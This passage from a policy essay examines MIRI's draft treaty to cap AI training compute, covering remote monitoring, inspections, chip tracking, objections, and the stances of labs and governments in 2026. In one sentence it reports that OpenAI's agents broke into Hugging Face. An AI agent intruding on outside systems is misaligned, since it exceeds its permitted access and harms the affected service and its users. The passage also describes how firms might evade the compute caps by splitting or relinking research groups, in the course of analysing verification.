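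To enforce the limits, Aguirre would require large clusters to get regular permission from a remote "governor" that receives data on what they are computing. This requirement starts at 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100e, so it wouldn't apply to two private servers. The governor system also needs secure hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, so their draft starts with on-site inspectors.

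It could be hard to tell separate systems from parts of one larger system. Dean's researchers would fit under the cap if their owner divided them into nine groups that never shared results. Under Aguirre's definition, the compute used to produce an AI output also counts toward the total for any output it feeds into, unless a person significantly changes the material first. A company might therefore connect the groups by having employees edit each group's findings and pass them to the others.

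### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that these rules would burden ordinary computing. A university laboratory with three servers would have to give up physical control of them, and every data center above the limit would have to admit monitors. Scher and colleagues answer that researchers already use remote chips through cloud companies, and that sensitive sites such as military data centers could have less intrusive checks. Remote access would suit most users, but not a laboratory that studies the hardware itself. The research bans would do more harm, because they would stop useful work along with dangerous work.

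Those bans also threaten free speech and give governments new powers over researchers. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that American courts have never settled whether the government may automatically classify nuclear information that private citizens discover. They argue that an unregulated race is worse for liberty, since it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument will mostly persuade readers who already expect superintelligence soon, and it doesn't show that governments would use the new powers only for their stated purpose.

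Scher and colleagues also defend searching for old chips against the objection that new ones will soon outnumber them. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s, gathered in one place, could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

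Falling compute requirements are the most serious technical problem. If they kept falling threefold each year, the cluster limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would fall to the level of ordinary computers after about four or five years. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring such computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would stop the fall in requirements by banning the research that causes it, but progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs about sevenfold.

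The opposite criticism is that the draft leaves too many chips in the world. If a government seized OpenAI's end-2025 fleet and could make all the chips work together, it could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in three or four days. The draft requires twelve months' notice for withdrawal, but a government could break the agreement without giving notice. Destroying the chips would give other countries years to react, but Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. They rely instead on quick detection and the threat of sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes.

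Countries that never joined the treaty could also keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. MIRI argues that a coalition could still succeed without every country if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This argument is plausible for large training runs, since so few companies can make the chips, but it is much weaker for a country that already has a few thousand of them.

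### Where companies and governments stand

AI companies have become more open to a slowdown. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). According to Willison, 1,324 people had signed by August 2, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

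The letter's central request is an international effort to develop ways "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", not an immediate pause. A company can support the letter without committing to MIRI's limits. It can also want the option of slowing down together with its rivals while refusing to slow down alone. Verification matters to these companies because each would need to know that its rivals had slowed down too.

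In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Such talks come early in MIRI's proposed path to its agreement. The two governments would first issue joint commitments and track chips at home, then open secure channels and warn each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after that. The Chip Security Act would help track chips, but only exported ones.

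MIRI's draft would also require the United States to reverse part of its four-year-old policy of restricting China's access to advanced chips. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, because inspectors would monitor the chips wherever they went.
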